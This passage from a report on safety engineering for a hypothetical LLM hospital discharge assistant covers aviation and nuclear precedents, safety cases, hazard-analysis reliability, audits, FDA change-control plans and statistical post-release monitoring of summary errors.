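EASA published its first proposed AI rules on 10 November 2025, in response to the AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the rules cover supervised and unsupervised learning and leave generative AI for later. The comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to the comments when AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* appeared in September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

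In June 2026, EASA also released a draft of its third concept paper, a non-binding document that explores what later rules might require, and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge) and highly automated systems. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on its opening chapters, reports that the draft now covers language models, but that developers could use off-the-shelf models only for functions whose criticality is strictly limited. While the rules are unfinished, EASA has applied its earlier concept papers to individual projects through special conditions, requirements written for a product that the normal rules do not fit.

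EASA's approach replaces some of the missing traceability with a declared *operational domain*, the set of conditions in which the developer has shown that the system works. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI into four levels. Level 0 AI processes information without direct contact with a user, level 1 assists a person, level 2 acts under human oversight, and level 3 acts with little or no human intervention in real time. The discharge assistant is at level 1 when it drafts a summary, level 2 when it sends a list to the pharmacy under a doctor's oversight, and level 3 when it sends the list without oversight.

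EASA also says that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests asking whether the person's role is realistic in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. It is willing to waive qualification for AI tools whose outputs somebody fully and independently verifies. A doctor's review of the assistant's draft would not meet that condition, because clinicians tend to verify only part of a draft, and they read it before they check the record, so their check is not independent. A pharmacist could provide an independent check by compiling the drug list from the orders without seeing the draft, but this would use up much of the time the assistant saves. The hospital could reserve this check for insulin, anticoagulants and a few other dangerous drugs.

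### Nuclear plants

Nuclear operators need a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) in the United Kingdom, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in the United States or the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission. They must submit a safety analysis that shows how the plant survives a defined set of accidents. For new reactors, regulators also expect a probabilistic analysis that estimates how often combinations of failures would damage the core.

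The NRC uses one core damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years as a benchmark, and Canada expects new plants to have fewer than one in 100,000. The ONR instead sets targets for the yearly risk that accidents at a site will kill any given person outside it. Its objective is a risk below 1 in a million, and it says new plants should at least meet 1 in 10,000.

Nuclear engineers combine the calculation with *defence in depth*, a series of protective layers, each of which should still work if the one before it fails. The International Atomic Energy Agency describes five layers, and the assistant could have a counterpart for each.

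| Layer | At a reactor | For the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent problems | Cautious design and sound construction | The software drafts only from kinds of record that the team has tested |
| Detect and correct them | Controls that return the plant to normal | Filters compare doses and allergies with the record |
| Control an accident | Emergency cooling | The software withholds an outdated list and alerts the ward |
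| Limit a severe accident | A containment building | The pharmacist holds back a suspicious drug and calls the ward |
| Protect people afterwards | Shelter and evacuation | The hospital traces patients who received a wrong list and phones them |

An engineer used to defence in depth would have objected to the FMEA worksheet before looking at the scores, because its only control is the doctor's review. The STPA's control structure also lacks the fourth layer, since it includes no way for the pharmacist to contact the ward.

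Layers help only if the same cause does not defeat several of them, so nuclear designers also use *diverse* systems that do the same job in different ways. At Sizewell B in England, a computer-based system can shut down the reactor, and a second protection system without software backs it up, so the two cannot share a software bug.

A simple calculation shows how much diversity is worth. Suppose two checks each fail on 1 record in 100. If they fail independently, both fail on 1 record in 10,000. If 10 per cent of each check's failures come from a cause that defeats both, such as an ambiguous note, the chance that both fail is

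0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011,

or about 1 in 900. Two language models have probably learned from much of the same text, so the shared fraction could well be higher than 10 per cent. A comparison with the hospital's stop orders has less in common with the model, and it is the better second check wherever doctors enter those orders.

In September 2024, the three regulators published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which offers principles but creates no new requirements. They ask developers to keep applying established safety engineering and to consider both how autonomous an AI system is and how serious its failure would be, an approach similar to the FDA's proposed grid. The document sets no acceptable failure rate for an AI component, so an operator who wanted to use one in a critical role would have to justify its safety from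 first principles.

Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, doubt that the nuclear industry's probabilistic analysis can work for language models. The analysis multiplies the frequency of each possible event by its consequence and adds up the results, so it requires a list of the events. Nobody can complete that list for an LLM, especially when attackers adapt. The paper proposes a catalogue of more than 100 strategies that don't need probabilities, such as using several different filters and having the software hand over to a human when something looks abnormal. A team reviewed the catalogue for a product that, like the assistant, retrieves documents for a language model. It judged 15 per cent of the strategies highly promising and new to the project, and had already considered or adopted another 31 per cent. These figures reflect the team's opinions of the strategies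 and do not show that hallucinations became rarer.

Their objection is convincing for attacks, but it shouldn't extend to ordinary errors, whose rates testers can measure. Gutfraind and Bier expect a shift towards probabilities as data accumulate. It makes sense to use measured rates where they exist and to add layers of protection where they don't.

### A narrower domain and a way to stop

These industries' cautious approach to learned components depends mostly on two conditions: the component works in a narrow domain, and a conventional system or a person can take over when it fails. An LLM on its own meets neither condition, but the manufacturer can partly meet both through the design of the system around it.

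The discharge assistant's domain could be adults on wards that use the allergy field, with notes in one language and no more documents than retrieval can return. Ordinary software can check these conditions before the model starts, and leave the summary to the doctor if any of them fails. But the assistant would then not draft summaries for many long and complicated stays, where a draft saves the most time.

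Other boundaries are harder to enforce because they depend on what the text means. No simple rule can detect that a sentence in a surgeon's note is the only record that a drug was stopped, and a language model used to find such sentences would itself need testing. Cars have a milder version of this problem when a camera fails to recognise fog. For the assistant, the problem affects one of the most dangerous hazards on the list, so the domain limit has to be combined with a ward rule requiring doctors to enter every stop order in the order system.

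A fallback is easier to provide for the assistant than for an aircraft, which has to keep flying. If the software produces no draft, the doctor writes the summary, as doctors did before. This works only while doctors still have the time and the practice. If a hospital cuts staff because the assistant saves work, the remaining doctors may not have time to write the summaries, so the manufacturer should state the staffing it assumes. Once the assistant also sends medication lists to pharmacies, simply stopping is no longer safe, because a patient may go without insulin. The fallback then has to send something, such as a list that ordinary software builds from signed orders and a pharmacist confirms.

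Ordinary software could build the drug and allergy lists, which is the split that UpDoc's clearance suggested and the closest the assistant can come to the car industry's decomposition. This would remove many of the severe rows from the model's worksheet, but the row for dropping the word "suspicious" from the scan results would remain.

### Developers of general-purpose AI

The companies that build foundation models have no comparable rules yet. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that deadlines followed in December. By 31 December each company is to form a team that monitors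 model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The companies also aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance by then. There is no deadline for finishing the audits. The deadlines also don't come with hazard classes, tolerated failure rates or a declared operating domain, and an operating domain would be hard to write for a model that people use for almost anything. An audit could still help the assistant's manufacturer if the report named the model version and the failures the auditor found, but a clean report on the model would not show that it notices when a surgeon has stopped warfarin.

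## Assembling the safety file and auditing it

By now the assistant's manufacturer has a hazard list, an FMEA worksheet, an STPA, a set of scenarios and many test results. An auditor will start by trying to trace one hazard through the risk management file.

### One allergy, from hazard to signature

The table traces the omitted allergy through the file. The test results and approver are invented. The team keeps separate entries for wards that use the allergy field and wards that do not, because its software check depends on that field.

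| | Wards that use the allergy field | Wards that record allergies in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | An antibiotic the patient is allergic to | The same |
| Harm | Severe allergic reaction (severity 5) | The same |
| Cause | Retrieval misses the allergy or the model drops it | The same, but more often |
| Controls | Software blocks the signature until the draft matches the field; a doctor reviews the draft | A doctor reviews the draft |
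| Tests | 900 past records; 300 planted omissions for the software; 200 for doctors | 300 past records |
| Results | No omissions in 900 drafts; the software blocked 285 of 300; doctors caught 140 of 200 | 6 omissions in 300 drafts |
| Residual risk | 0.1 severe reactions per million summaries | 12 per million |
| Limit | 2 per million | 2 per million |
| Decision | Accept | Reject; the software refuses to draft on these wards |
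| Approver | Dr Helen Marsh, medical director | Dr Helen Marsh, medical director |

A reader should be able to recalculate the residual risk. On wards that use the field, 900 clean drafts put the omission rate below 1 in 300 with 95 per cent confidence. The software missed 5 per cent of the planted omissions and doctors missed 30 per cent. The last two factors, for a conflicting drug and a severe reaction, keep their assumed values:

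1/300 × 0.05 × 0.30 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.0000001

If a conflicting drug followed in 40 per cent of cases, the risk would be 2 per million, which only just meets the limit.

If free-text wards produced 5 per cent of a hospital's summaries, the average risk across all wards would be about 0.7 per million. A manufacturer that recorded only this average could have accepted the risk, although patients on a few wards faced six times the limit.

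The approver's signature also needs a stated meaning. UK government guidance on defence safety cases distinguishes three meanings. Someone who *agrees* a document confirms that, as far as they know, it fairly represents the situation. Someone who *endorses* it confirms that it follows policy and good practice, and someone who *authorises* it confirms that it may be issued. Dr Marsh should authorise the entry, and the engineer who ran the tests should agree it. If both sign without stating which they are doing, an auditor cannot tell who decided that the risk was acceptable.

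### The same evidence as a safety case

The trace records what the team did about the allergy, and a safety case adds the reasons for believing that this was enough. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, says the practice grew out of disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. The logic of a safety case comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who separated a claim from the data behind it, the reason the data support it, and the exceptions that would defeat it.

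| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| On wards that use the allergy field, omitted allergies cause at most 2 severe reactions per million summaries | Few drafts omit an allergy, and two checks stop most of those | The calculation in the trace | Nobody has measured how often a conflicting drug follows |
| The model omits an allergy from at most 1 draft in 300 | The test records are typical of these wards | 900 drafts without an omission | All the records came from one hospital group |
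| The software stops 95% of omissions | It compares the draft with the field and does not rely on the model | 285 of 300 planted omissions blocked | The model may tend to drop the allergies that the software also misses, such as those entered under a brand name |
| Doctors catch 70% of the rest | They compare the draft with the record before signing | 140 of 200 planted omissions caught | Doctors who know that software checks the allergies may stop checking them |
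| The assistant drafts only on wards that use the field | The software refuses requests from other wards | The ward list and a log of refused requests | A doctor on a listed ward may still write an allergy only in a note |

The team can calculate how much some of these doubts matter. If doctors stopped checking allergies, the risk would rise to 0.33 per million, which is still acceptable. If a conflicting drug also followed in 40 per cent of cases, the risk would reach 6.7 per million. The doubt about notes is harder to dismiss, because the software misses every allergy that is absent from the field. The manufacturer could search the notes on the listed wards for such allergies.

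Hawkins recommends separating three kinds of argument. A *risk argument* covers only what causes or prevents the hazard. A *confidence argument* gives reasons to trust the evidence, such as good agreement among the graders. An *operational argument* covers what has to stay true in use, such as the ward list. Mixing them tends to produce long documents in which the reader loses track of the risk.

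Some researchers propose calculating a figure for confidence in the whole safety case, but a NASA report found little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results in practice. Even a trustworthy figure would be less useful to an auditor than a specific, stated doubt, because someone can investigate the doubt.

### Nimrod and confirmation bias

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. In passages quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the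 Haddon-Cave Review*, he blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and said that writing the safety case had become a paperwork exercise.

In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed the faults of the military's safety cases, including their length, obscure language, lack of input from operators, and audits that covered only process. His review proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases".

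Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, thinks poor work is not the only problem, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook other evidence. In the mailing-list discussion *NYTimes*, an opponent of safety cases who prefers detailed rules based on past experience adds that reviewers have the same bias. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that writing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible.

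Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), who defend safety cases, call the risk of confirmation bias credible but reject the premise that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. Leveson has also written that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". The comparison is weak evidence against safety cases, since drilling at sea would be dangerous under any system of regulation.

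Detailed rules work best when regulators have long experience of a technology, and no regulator has that with language models in hospitals. A safety case for the assistant therefore seems hard to avoid, so it is important to limit the bias. Hawkins proposes that developers stop after each level of the argument, look for ways to defeat it and address them before continuing, then submit the case to independent review. This should help, though Hawkins only illustrates the method on an insulin pump and does not test whether it reduces bias. Independence was not enough for the Nimrod, which also had an independent adviser, so the reviewer needs an explicit instruction to look for reasons the system might be unsafe. Gangopadhyay and colleagues found several studies in which language models generated objections to safety cases. This is a fairly safe use of a model as long as nobody treats a lack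 of objections as reassurance, because a bad objection takes up only a few minutes of a reviewer's time.

### The audit

An auditor who checked only that every box had an entry could have approved a file like the Nimrod's. The five steps below test the content of the entries.

| Step | A good answer | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pick hazards and follow them down to the tests | The test for the omitted allergy fails any draft that lacks the allergy | The link leads to a report on "overall accuracy" that does not mention allergies |
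| Pick incidents and follow them up to the hazards | The file has a matching entry, or somebody added one and reassessed the risk | Somebody closed the report as "user error" |
| Re-run some tests | The manufacturer runs them on the same version, and the failure rate is consistent with the reported one | The supplier has withdrawn that version of the model |
| Interview the people who scored severity | Each of them, interviewed alone, describes the same harm and gives a similar score | "We gave it a 3 because a 4 would have meant a redesign" |
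| Compare the tested system with the one in the hospital | The settings match, or a record explains every difference and the retest | The hospital loosened the dose filter in March and told nobody |

The auditor should choose which hazards to trace, because a manufacturer will offer its best examples. The sample should include every hazard that could kill someone and a random selection of the others. If one trace in ten is broken, 29 random traces have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one broken trace.

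**Incidents.** Comparing the analysis with incident reports can reveal hazards the team never listed. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) reports such a comparison at an English hospital trust, where two teams had each carried out an FMEA on the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Of 22 relevant incidents that staff had reported over three years, 9 were of types the teams had not identified. Seven of those 9 were omitted doses, the most common kind of incident in the sample. A consultant who reviewed the analysis also noticed that it left out checking for allergies. Staff do not report every incident, so the auditor should also look at complaints and the corrections doctors make to drafts. Before release, the incidents can come from a pilot or from similar products.

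**Tests.** A language model may write a different draft each time, so the auditor compares failure rates. Suppose the auditor re-runs 100 of the 900 allergy records and finds two omissions. If the true rate were 1 in 300, two or more omissions would occur only about 4 per cent of the time, so the manufacturer would need to explain the result. The auditor should also test some new records, in case the team has adjusted the assistant to suit the old ones.

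Severity scores depend heavily on who gives them. In Westgard QC's *Pop Quiz*, a hospital pharmacist recalls that when members of an FMEA team change halfway through, "things change dramatically". *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) compared two contractors competing to supply the same British military equipment. The contractors gave the same severity to 23 of the 35 hazards they had in common. For two hazards, one contractor's rating was "negligible" and the other's "catastrophic". Most of the large differences had a reasonable explanation, such as more toxic materials in one design, and an interview should bring out such explanations.

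The auditor should also ask how much time the scorers had. In a hospital trial described in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff proposed 19 topics and completed 8 analyses. Lack of time stopped 7 of the other 11. A manufacturer under pressure to release a product may complete the form even if its scorers lacked time.

**Configuration.** The auditor can check the instructions, filters and retrieval settings by comparing *hashes*. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one character. This does not work for a foundation model on the supplier's computers, so the auditor has to rely on the supplier's version number and on repeating some tests on the hospital's live system.

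### How far independent teams agree

An audit can show that a team followed its method properly, but the safety file is still weak evidence if another competent team would have produced a different one.

The result from the English hospital trust is discouraging for FMEA. The two teams described the same five main steps in using the antibiotics, and each listed 50 failures, but only 17 were on both lists. Their scores also differed so much that they would have fixed different failures first.

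The overlap gives a rough idea of how much both teams missed. Biologists estimate animal populations by catching some animals, marking them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Caseley and colleagues apply the same reasoning to hazards:

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

For the hospital teams, this gives 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147 failures. Together they listed 83, so about 64 would be missing. The formula assumes that the teams worked independently and that every failure was equally easy to find. If both teams found the obvious ones, the true total is probably higher.

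The military contractors did better. Both used HAZOP, checklists and experience from earlier projects. Halfway through the assessment, they had found 56 different hazards between them, 22 of which were on both lists. By the end, 35 of 46 were on both lists, and the formula gave a total of about 47. Some of the improvement may be due to how the lists were compared, because a different auditor matched them the second time and often had to judge whether two descriptions meant the same hazard.

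Schmidt and Herbig (2019), in *PHAs at Identical Plants*, studied HAZOPs of two industrial processes that each ran at several sites. A hazard was as likely to appear in only one site's study as in all of them. They conclude that HAZOP is not objective, and that its value lies in the discipline it imposes and the record it leaves.

There is less evidence on STPA. When analysts applied it to the same system twice, their agreement with their own earlier results was weak to moderate. According to *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023), one likely cause is that analysts draw the control structure differently, and the rest of the analysis depends on it. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), 21 students analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision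 warning system. STPA produced more distinct safety requirements than FMEA or fault trees but took longer. This supports using STPA but does not show that its results are repeatable.

Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, tries to make the last step of STPA more repeatable by requiring four classes of scenario for each unsafe control action. For "the assistant sends a list that no doctor has signed", they would be:

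- The signature record correctly shows that the list is unsigned, but the assistant sends it anyway.
- The record wrongly shows a signature.
- The assistant does not send the list, but the pharmacy receives it, perhaps because the order system forwards a stored draft.
- The pharmacy receives nothing but acts as if it had, perhaps because a nurse reads the draft over the phone.

Analysts studying software can easily miss the nurse's phone call. An auditor can also see immediately whether a class is empty. Thomas reports that the procedure revealed overlooked scenarios in every project that used it and made results more consistent, but gives no figures for agreement between analysts. Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook, so an independent test would be useful.

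Combining several people's work seems to help more than choosing the best analyst. Dallat and Salmon, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, found that individuals did poorly with another systems-based method, but their pooled results were much more valid. For the assistant, two small teams could analyse the medication list separately and then merge their results. If one team found 40 hazards, the other found 30 and 24 were on both lists, they would have found 46 of an estimated 50 hazards. The manufacturer would then know to keep looking, which it could not have learned from either list alone.

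### When a regulator could rely on the file

These results suggest that a regulator should treat a hazard list as dependent on who wrote it and when. It can still be good evidence if seven conditions hold. In the last column, "required" means that a law or standard mandates the condition.

| Condition | Reason | How to check it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer fixes acceptance criteria beforehand | A team that has seen the results can pick a limit they meet | The dated plan is older than the first test result | Required by ISO 14971, and by the EU AI Act for medical devices from August 2028 |
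| It justifies its coverage | Passing tests says nothing about situations that nobody listed | Every excluded category has a reason, and outsiders have looked for gaps | Partly required for automated cars in the EU; a proposal for medical LLMs |
| It measures agreement between analysts | Another team might have found different hazards | Two teams analyse the same part separately | Proposal |
| Independent people grade the tests | Developers have an interest in passing their own product | The auditor reads the graders' contracts and checks how many planted errors they caught | Proposal in the FDA's discussion paper |
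| Others can reproduce the tests | One good run of a model that varies proves little | The auditor re-runs a sample | Partly required: the EU AI Act will let notified bodies run their own tests |
| The manufacturer has the facts about the foundation model | It cannot control faults it does not know about | The supplier's contract covers versions, known faults and notice of changes | Partly required: IEC 62304 asks for the version and a review of published faults |
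| It validates any LLM used in the analysis | The LLM may miss hazards or invent sources | The LLM analyses a system whose hazards experts have already listed | Partly required: ISO 13485 asks for validation of software used in the quality system |

Agreement is hard to measure because somebody has to decide when two entries describe the same hazard. Tetteh and colleagues found that an early version of their tool reported total disagreement between two models only because they used different names for the same controllers. When they switched from matching words to matching meanings, measured agreement rose by 43 to 61 percentage points. A manufacturer should therefore set its matching rule before it compares the lists, and the auditor should re-match a sample by hand. No regulator has set a minimum level of agreement, and there is too little evidence to choose one. For now, regulators could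 reasonably require manufacturers to report the level of agreement and investigate every severe hazard that only one team found.

An LLM that helps with the analysis needs to be validated on cases that cannot have been in its training data. Gangopadhyay and colleagues warn that published examples may be in that data, and recommend unpublished or newly written cases with an expert analysis for comparison. The assistant's manufacturer could use the file of an older product, count the severe hazards that the LLM misses, and repeat the test to see how much the results vary. It should not rely entirely on another model to mark the results, because agreement (kappa) was only 0.39 when Tetteh and colleagues compared an LLM judge with their own text-scanning program.

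The manufacturer also needs records of how it used the LLM. Tetteh and colleagues' tool records the model, its settings and hashes of the inputs for every run, and adds a dated log entry for every call. It will not produce a report for distribution while its automatic checks show errors, unless an engineer records a reason for overriding them. An auditor could start by reviewing those overrides.

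The manufacturer can meet most of these conditions itself, but only the supplier can provide the facts about the foundation model. If the supplier refuses, a regulator could still accept a claim that does not depend on those facts. The manufacturer would assume that the model omits every recorded allergy, and the software check would then have to stop about 98 per cent of omissions. In the invented test it stopped 95 per cent, so Dr Marsh could not yet sign on that basis.

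## Keeping the analysis valid after release

Dr Marsh's signature covers one version of the assistant, used by particular doctors on particular wards, and any of these can change the week after she signs. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting* (2024) describes how UC San Diego Health used an AI tool to look for COVID-19 in chest X-rays. At first the tool influenced decisions in 20 per cent of cases. As testing for the virus improved, doctors had less use for it, and the hospital stopped using it in 2020.

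### What reopens the file

| Change | Example | Part of the file to reopen | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier replaces the model | Configuration, occurrence scores, residual risk of every row that depends on the model | All severe scenarios, the 900 allergy records, the planted omissions for the software check |
| Edited instructions | "Keep the summary to one page" | FMEA rows on omissions and changed words | All severe scenarios and a sample of the others |
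| Changed records | The hospital introduces a new note template | Causes that involve retrieval, list of permitted wards, operational profile | Retrieval tests and planted omissions in the new format |
| New users | A rehabilitation ward starts using the assistant | Intended use, misuse, hazard list, control structure | Scenarios for the new patients, planted errors for the new doctors |
| New habits of trust | Doctors stop checking allergies | Detectability scores, the 30 per cent miss rate | Planted errors on normal shifts |

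The software check needs to be retested with each new model version, even if the check itself has not changed, because the new model may omit different allergies, including more of those the check misses.

The manufacturer knows when it edits its own instructions, but it may not hear about new templates, new users or changes in doctors' habits. Lenz points out that US quality rules require new verification after a design change, but performance can drift without a design change. The manufacturer therefore has to ask hospitals about new templates and users, and measure doctors' habits itself.

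### Predetermined change control plans

A US manufacturer normally needs a new submission before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A *predetermined change control plan* offers another route. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can later make the changes in it without a new submission. The first such plans date from 2020, according to Covington, before Congress wrote them into law. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of an agency webinar, describes three parts, which for the assistant might read as follows:

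- The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the performance the changed device must reach. "Move to the supplier's next model version. At most 1 draft in 300 may omit a recorded allergy."
- The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce the change. "Run the 900 allergy records and accept no omissions. Run every severity-5 scenario ten times. Keep the old version available for three months."
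- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and explains how the protocol reduces the risks. "The new version may drop allergies that the software check also misses, so the protocol repeats the planted omissions."

If the new version passes, the manufacturer releases it and records the analysis in its quality system. If the new version omits an allergy in any of the 900 drafts, the plan no longer covers it, and the manufacturer usually has to make a new submission under the ordinary rules. The same applies if the manufacturer meets the target but departs from the agreed method.

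The plan is optional, and the FDA authorises it with a specific version of the device. A manufacturer that makes a significant change outside the plan, such as letting the assistant send lists to pharmacies, has to submit the device again and re-establish the plan. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers all three main routes to market.

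### When the supplier makes the change

Such a plan works when the manufacturer knows what will change and can test it before any patient is affected. The manufacturer may be unable to do either when a supplier updates a model that runs on the supplier's own computers. A plan to "move to the next model version" doesn't describe the change, because nobody outside the supplier knows how the next version will differ. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes the same problem for changes to retrieval and instructions, although the manufacturer controls those changes.

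The manufacturer could define the change by the tests it must pass instead of by its content. It is not settled whether the FDA would accept such an open description. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks how to handle changes by suppliers, and Arnold & Porter report that the options range from a note in the manufacturer's quality system to FDA authorisation in advance.

Meanwhile the manufacturer can protect itself by contract. *Version pinning* obliges the supplier to keep providing one exact version. It works only until the supplier retires that version, so the contract also has to require enough notice for the retest. Grading 900 allergy drafts at ten minutes each takes 150 hours, and a failed retest could lead to months of work on a new submission. A manufacturer that downloads an open model and runs it itself doesn't rely on a supplier to keep the version available, but it has to maintain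 the computers and find a replacement when the model becomes outdated.

Repeated benchmarking checks whether the supplier has kept its promise. In 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether rerunning a test every night would be enough to catch an unannounced change. That depends on the size of the change. Suppose the assistant drafts summaries from the same 100 records every night, and ordinary software counts missing allergies. If the old version omits 1 in 300, three or more omissions will occur on about 0.5 per cent of nights, or about twice a year. If a new version omits 1 in 50, three or more will occur on about 32 per cent of nights, so an alarm set at three would sound after about three nights on average. This method is fast and cheap, but it cannot detect changes in the hospital, because the 100 records stay the same.

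### A weekly alarm

To detect changes in real use, somebody has to read real summaries. Suppose clinicians who did not write them review 200 signed summaries a week, chosen at random. Before release, 2 per cent contained a significant error, so the reviewers expect four a week. The number will vary by chance. If errors are independent, the probability of finding exactly k when the average is λ is close to

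e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!

The weekly error count follows a Poisson distribution. With λ = 4, the probability of ten or more errors in a week is about 0.8 per cent, so an alarm set at ten would sound falsely about once every two and a half years. If the true error rate doubles, λ becomes 8 and the alarm sounds in about 28 per cent of weeks. The average wait for an alarm is then 1/0.28, or about three and a half weeks.

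The table shows the benefit of a larger sample for a hospital group with 100,000 summaries a year, where a doubling of the fault rate adds about 38 faulty summaries a week.

| Reviewed each week | Errors expected | Alarm at | False alarm, per week | Chance of detecting a doubling, per week | Average wait | Extra errors before the alarm | Review time each week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 10 | 0.8% | 28% | 3.5 weeks | 136 | 33 hours |
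| 400 | 8 | 16 | 0.8% | 53% | 1.9 weeks | 72 | 67 hours |
| 800 | 16 | 27 | 0.7% | 83% | 1.2 weeks | 46 | 133 hours |

Reviewing 400 summaries a week instead of 200 avoids 64 faulty summaries each time the error rate doubles. If the rate doubles once a year, the hospital spends about 27 extra hours of clinicians' time for each faulty summary avoided. It would do better to review 800 a week for a month after any known change, and 200 a week the rest of the time.

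The rule is slow to detect small or local changes. With 200 summaries, a rise in the error rate from 2 to 3 per cent takes 12 weeks to detect on average. If one ward produces 5 per cent of the summaries and its error rate rises from 2 to 20 per cent, the overall rate reaches only 2.9 per cent and detection takes 14 weeks on average. The reviewers should therefore also check the results by ward.

Detection is even slower for rare errors. If 1 draft in 300 omits an allergy, reviewers would expect to see four omissions in six weeks of drafts, and the same rule would take about 21 weeks to detect a doubling of that rate. In signed summaries, which have passed the software check and the doctor's review, they would see a missing allergy about once in two years, so a single one should start an investigation even without an alarm.

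Reviewers should grade both the draft and the signed version to tell whether a change in the model or in the doctors set off the alarm. At the FDA's 2024 meeting, Nina Kottler of the company Radiology Partners described a review of 3,000 radiology reports. The AI-drafted conclusions contained a clinically significant error in 4.8 per cent of them, and radiologists' edits reduced this to 1 per cent. If those radiologists caught only half of the errors, the error rate in drafts would stay at 4.8 per cent, but the rate in signed reports would rise to 2.4 per cent.

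The FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring, and Hall Render add that the agency recognises these would need evaluation too. Suppose a second language model reads all 1,923 summaries in a week, catches 70 per cent of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the good ones. Clinicians would then check about 121 flagged summaries and find 27 errors, compared with four in a random sample of 200. The hospital could correct those 27 errors, but it would still need the random sample to find out what the second model misses.

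### Incidents and near misses

When somebody reports an incident, the team checks whether the hazard list covers it. If not, they add the hazard, estimate its risk and write a test scenario. If it does, they ask why the controls failed and whether such incidents happen more often than the file's estimate. Device makers already have to handle feedback and complaints under ISO 13485, as industry groups emphasise in RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*.

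Suppose a pharmacist sees warfarin on the medication list of a patient who has just been in hospital with a bleed, and spends half an hour trying to reach the ward before getting through. The patient is unharmed, but the near miss affects two parts of the file. It adds a case to the count of lists sent after orders changed, and it shows that the STPA's control structure has no line of communication from the pharmacist to the ward.

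Near misses are valuable because they are much more common than harm. Without the software check, the allergy chain led to only about one severe reaction every eight years in a hospital group with 100,000 summaries a year. Each year, doctors there would correct 140 of the 200 drafts that omit an allergy, so the manufacturer can learn from corrections much sooner than from reactions.

The other 60 omissions produce no reports, because nobody notices them. If doctors became careless and caught only 35 per cent of omissions, corrections would fall from 140 to 70 and missed omissions would rise from 60 to 130. The product would seem twice as good to a manufacturer that counts only corrections. A single clinician's correction may also be wrong, as Peter Elkin, a member of the FDA's committee, warned.

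The person who sees a harm may not connect it with the assistant. A family doctor treating an allergic reaction has no reason to suspect the software unless the summary states that an AI drafted it. According to RAPS, the American Hospital Association complains that the FDA's reporting tool has categories for malfunction, injury and death but none for risks specific to AI. A report that gives no model version would be hard to link to an update.

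Patient advocate Grace Cordovano asked the FDA's committee for a formal way for patients to report errors in AI output. Many patients know their own allergies, so a printed summary with a phone number for corrections would be a cheap additional check.

### Less evidence before release, more monitoring after it

The FDA's discussion paper asks whether the agency should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative AI device in return for more monitoring.

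Innolitics argues for this trade, and would gain business from it. A study before release tests one version on one group of patients, months before anyone uses the product, and the company has to pay for the study before the product earns anything. Monitoring after release covers the versions in use and the patients they are used on, and can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Companies would reach the market sooner with less capital, and the FDA would receive more data over the product's life. At the 2024 meeting, Keith Dreyer of Mass General Brigham also favoured continuous validation at each site, because AI tools change and many FDA-cleared tools get too little oversight once they are in use.

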